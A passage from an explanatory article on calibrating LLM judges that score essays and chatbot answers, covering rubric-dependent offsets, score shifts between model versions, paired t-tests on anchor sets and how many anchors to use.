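A single offset may also be too simple. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher towards good essays than weak ones. They showed no such pattern on the third set and were harsher towards weak essays on the fourth. The offset also depends on the rubric. When judges gave the Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, some became much stricter and others more lenient. A team that changes its rubric therefore needs to score the anchors again.

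### Noticing when the judge changes

Replacing a judge with a newer version can shift its scores as much as switching to another company's model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of versions on the Brazilian essays:

| Change of version | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
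| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could explain. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' average drop by 133 points without any change in their writing. Correcting each version with its own 100 anchors removed the false drop on average and left an error of at most 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

To detect a shift, the builder has both versions score the same essays and runs a paired t-test on the differences. Differences in essay quality cancel out, so a small sample can be enough. With 20 essays, the test caught four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. Sunkavalli also tried tracking weighted kappa with the human scores. With 20 essays, this method caught the 133-point shift 77% of the time, but it doesn't show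 whether the judge has become stricter or more lenient.

The number of anchors should depend on the smallest shift that matters. If the differences between versions have a standard deviation of $s$, detecting a shift of $d$ with 80% probability takes about

$$m = \frac{7.85\,s^2}{d^2}$$

anchors. If the shop wants to notice a shift of 0.3 on its five-point scale and $s$ is 0.6, it needs a little over 30. For pass/fail verdicts, it can count the anchors that change. If 12 answers go from pass to fail and only two go the other way, the probability of such a lopsided result by chance is about 1%.

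The shop should save the old judge's scores, because it may be unable to reproduce them. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English parts. Some model names also point to whatever version the provider currently offers, so the shop should choose a dated version where it can and rerun the anchors on a schedule.

If the chatbot starts making a new kind of mistake that the judge overlooks, the fixed anchors won't reveal it, because the judge's scores on those old answers won't change. So the director also has to label a small random sample of new answers from time to time, which the shop can use to update its correction.
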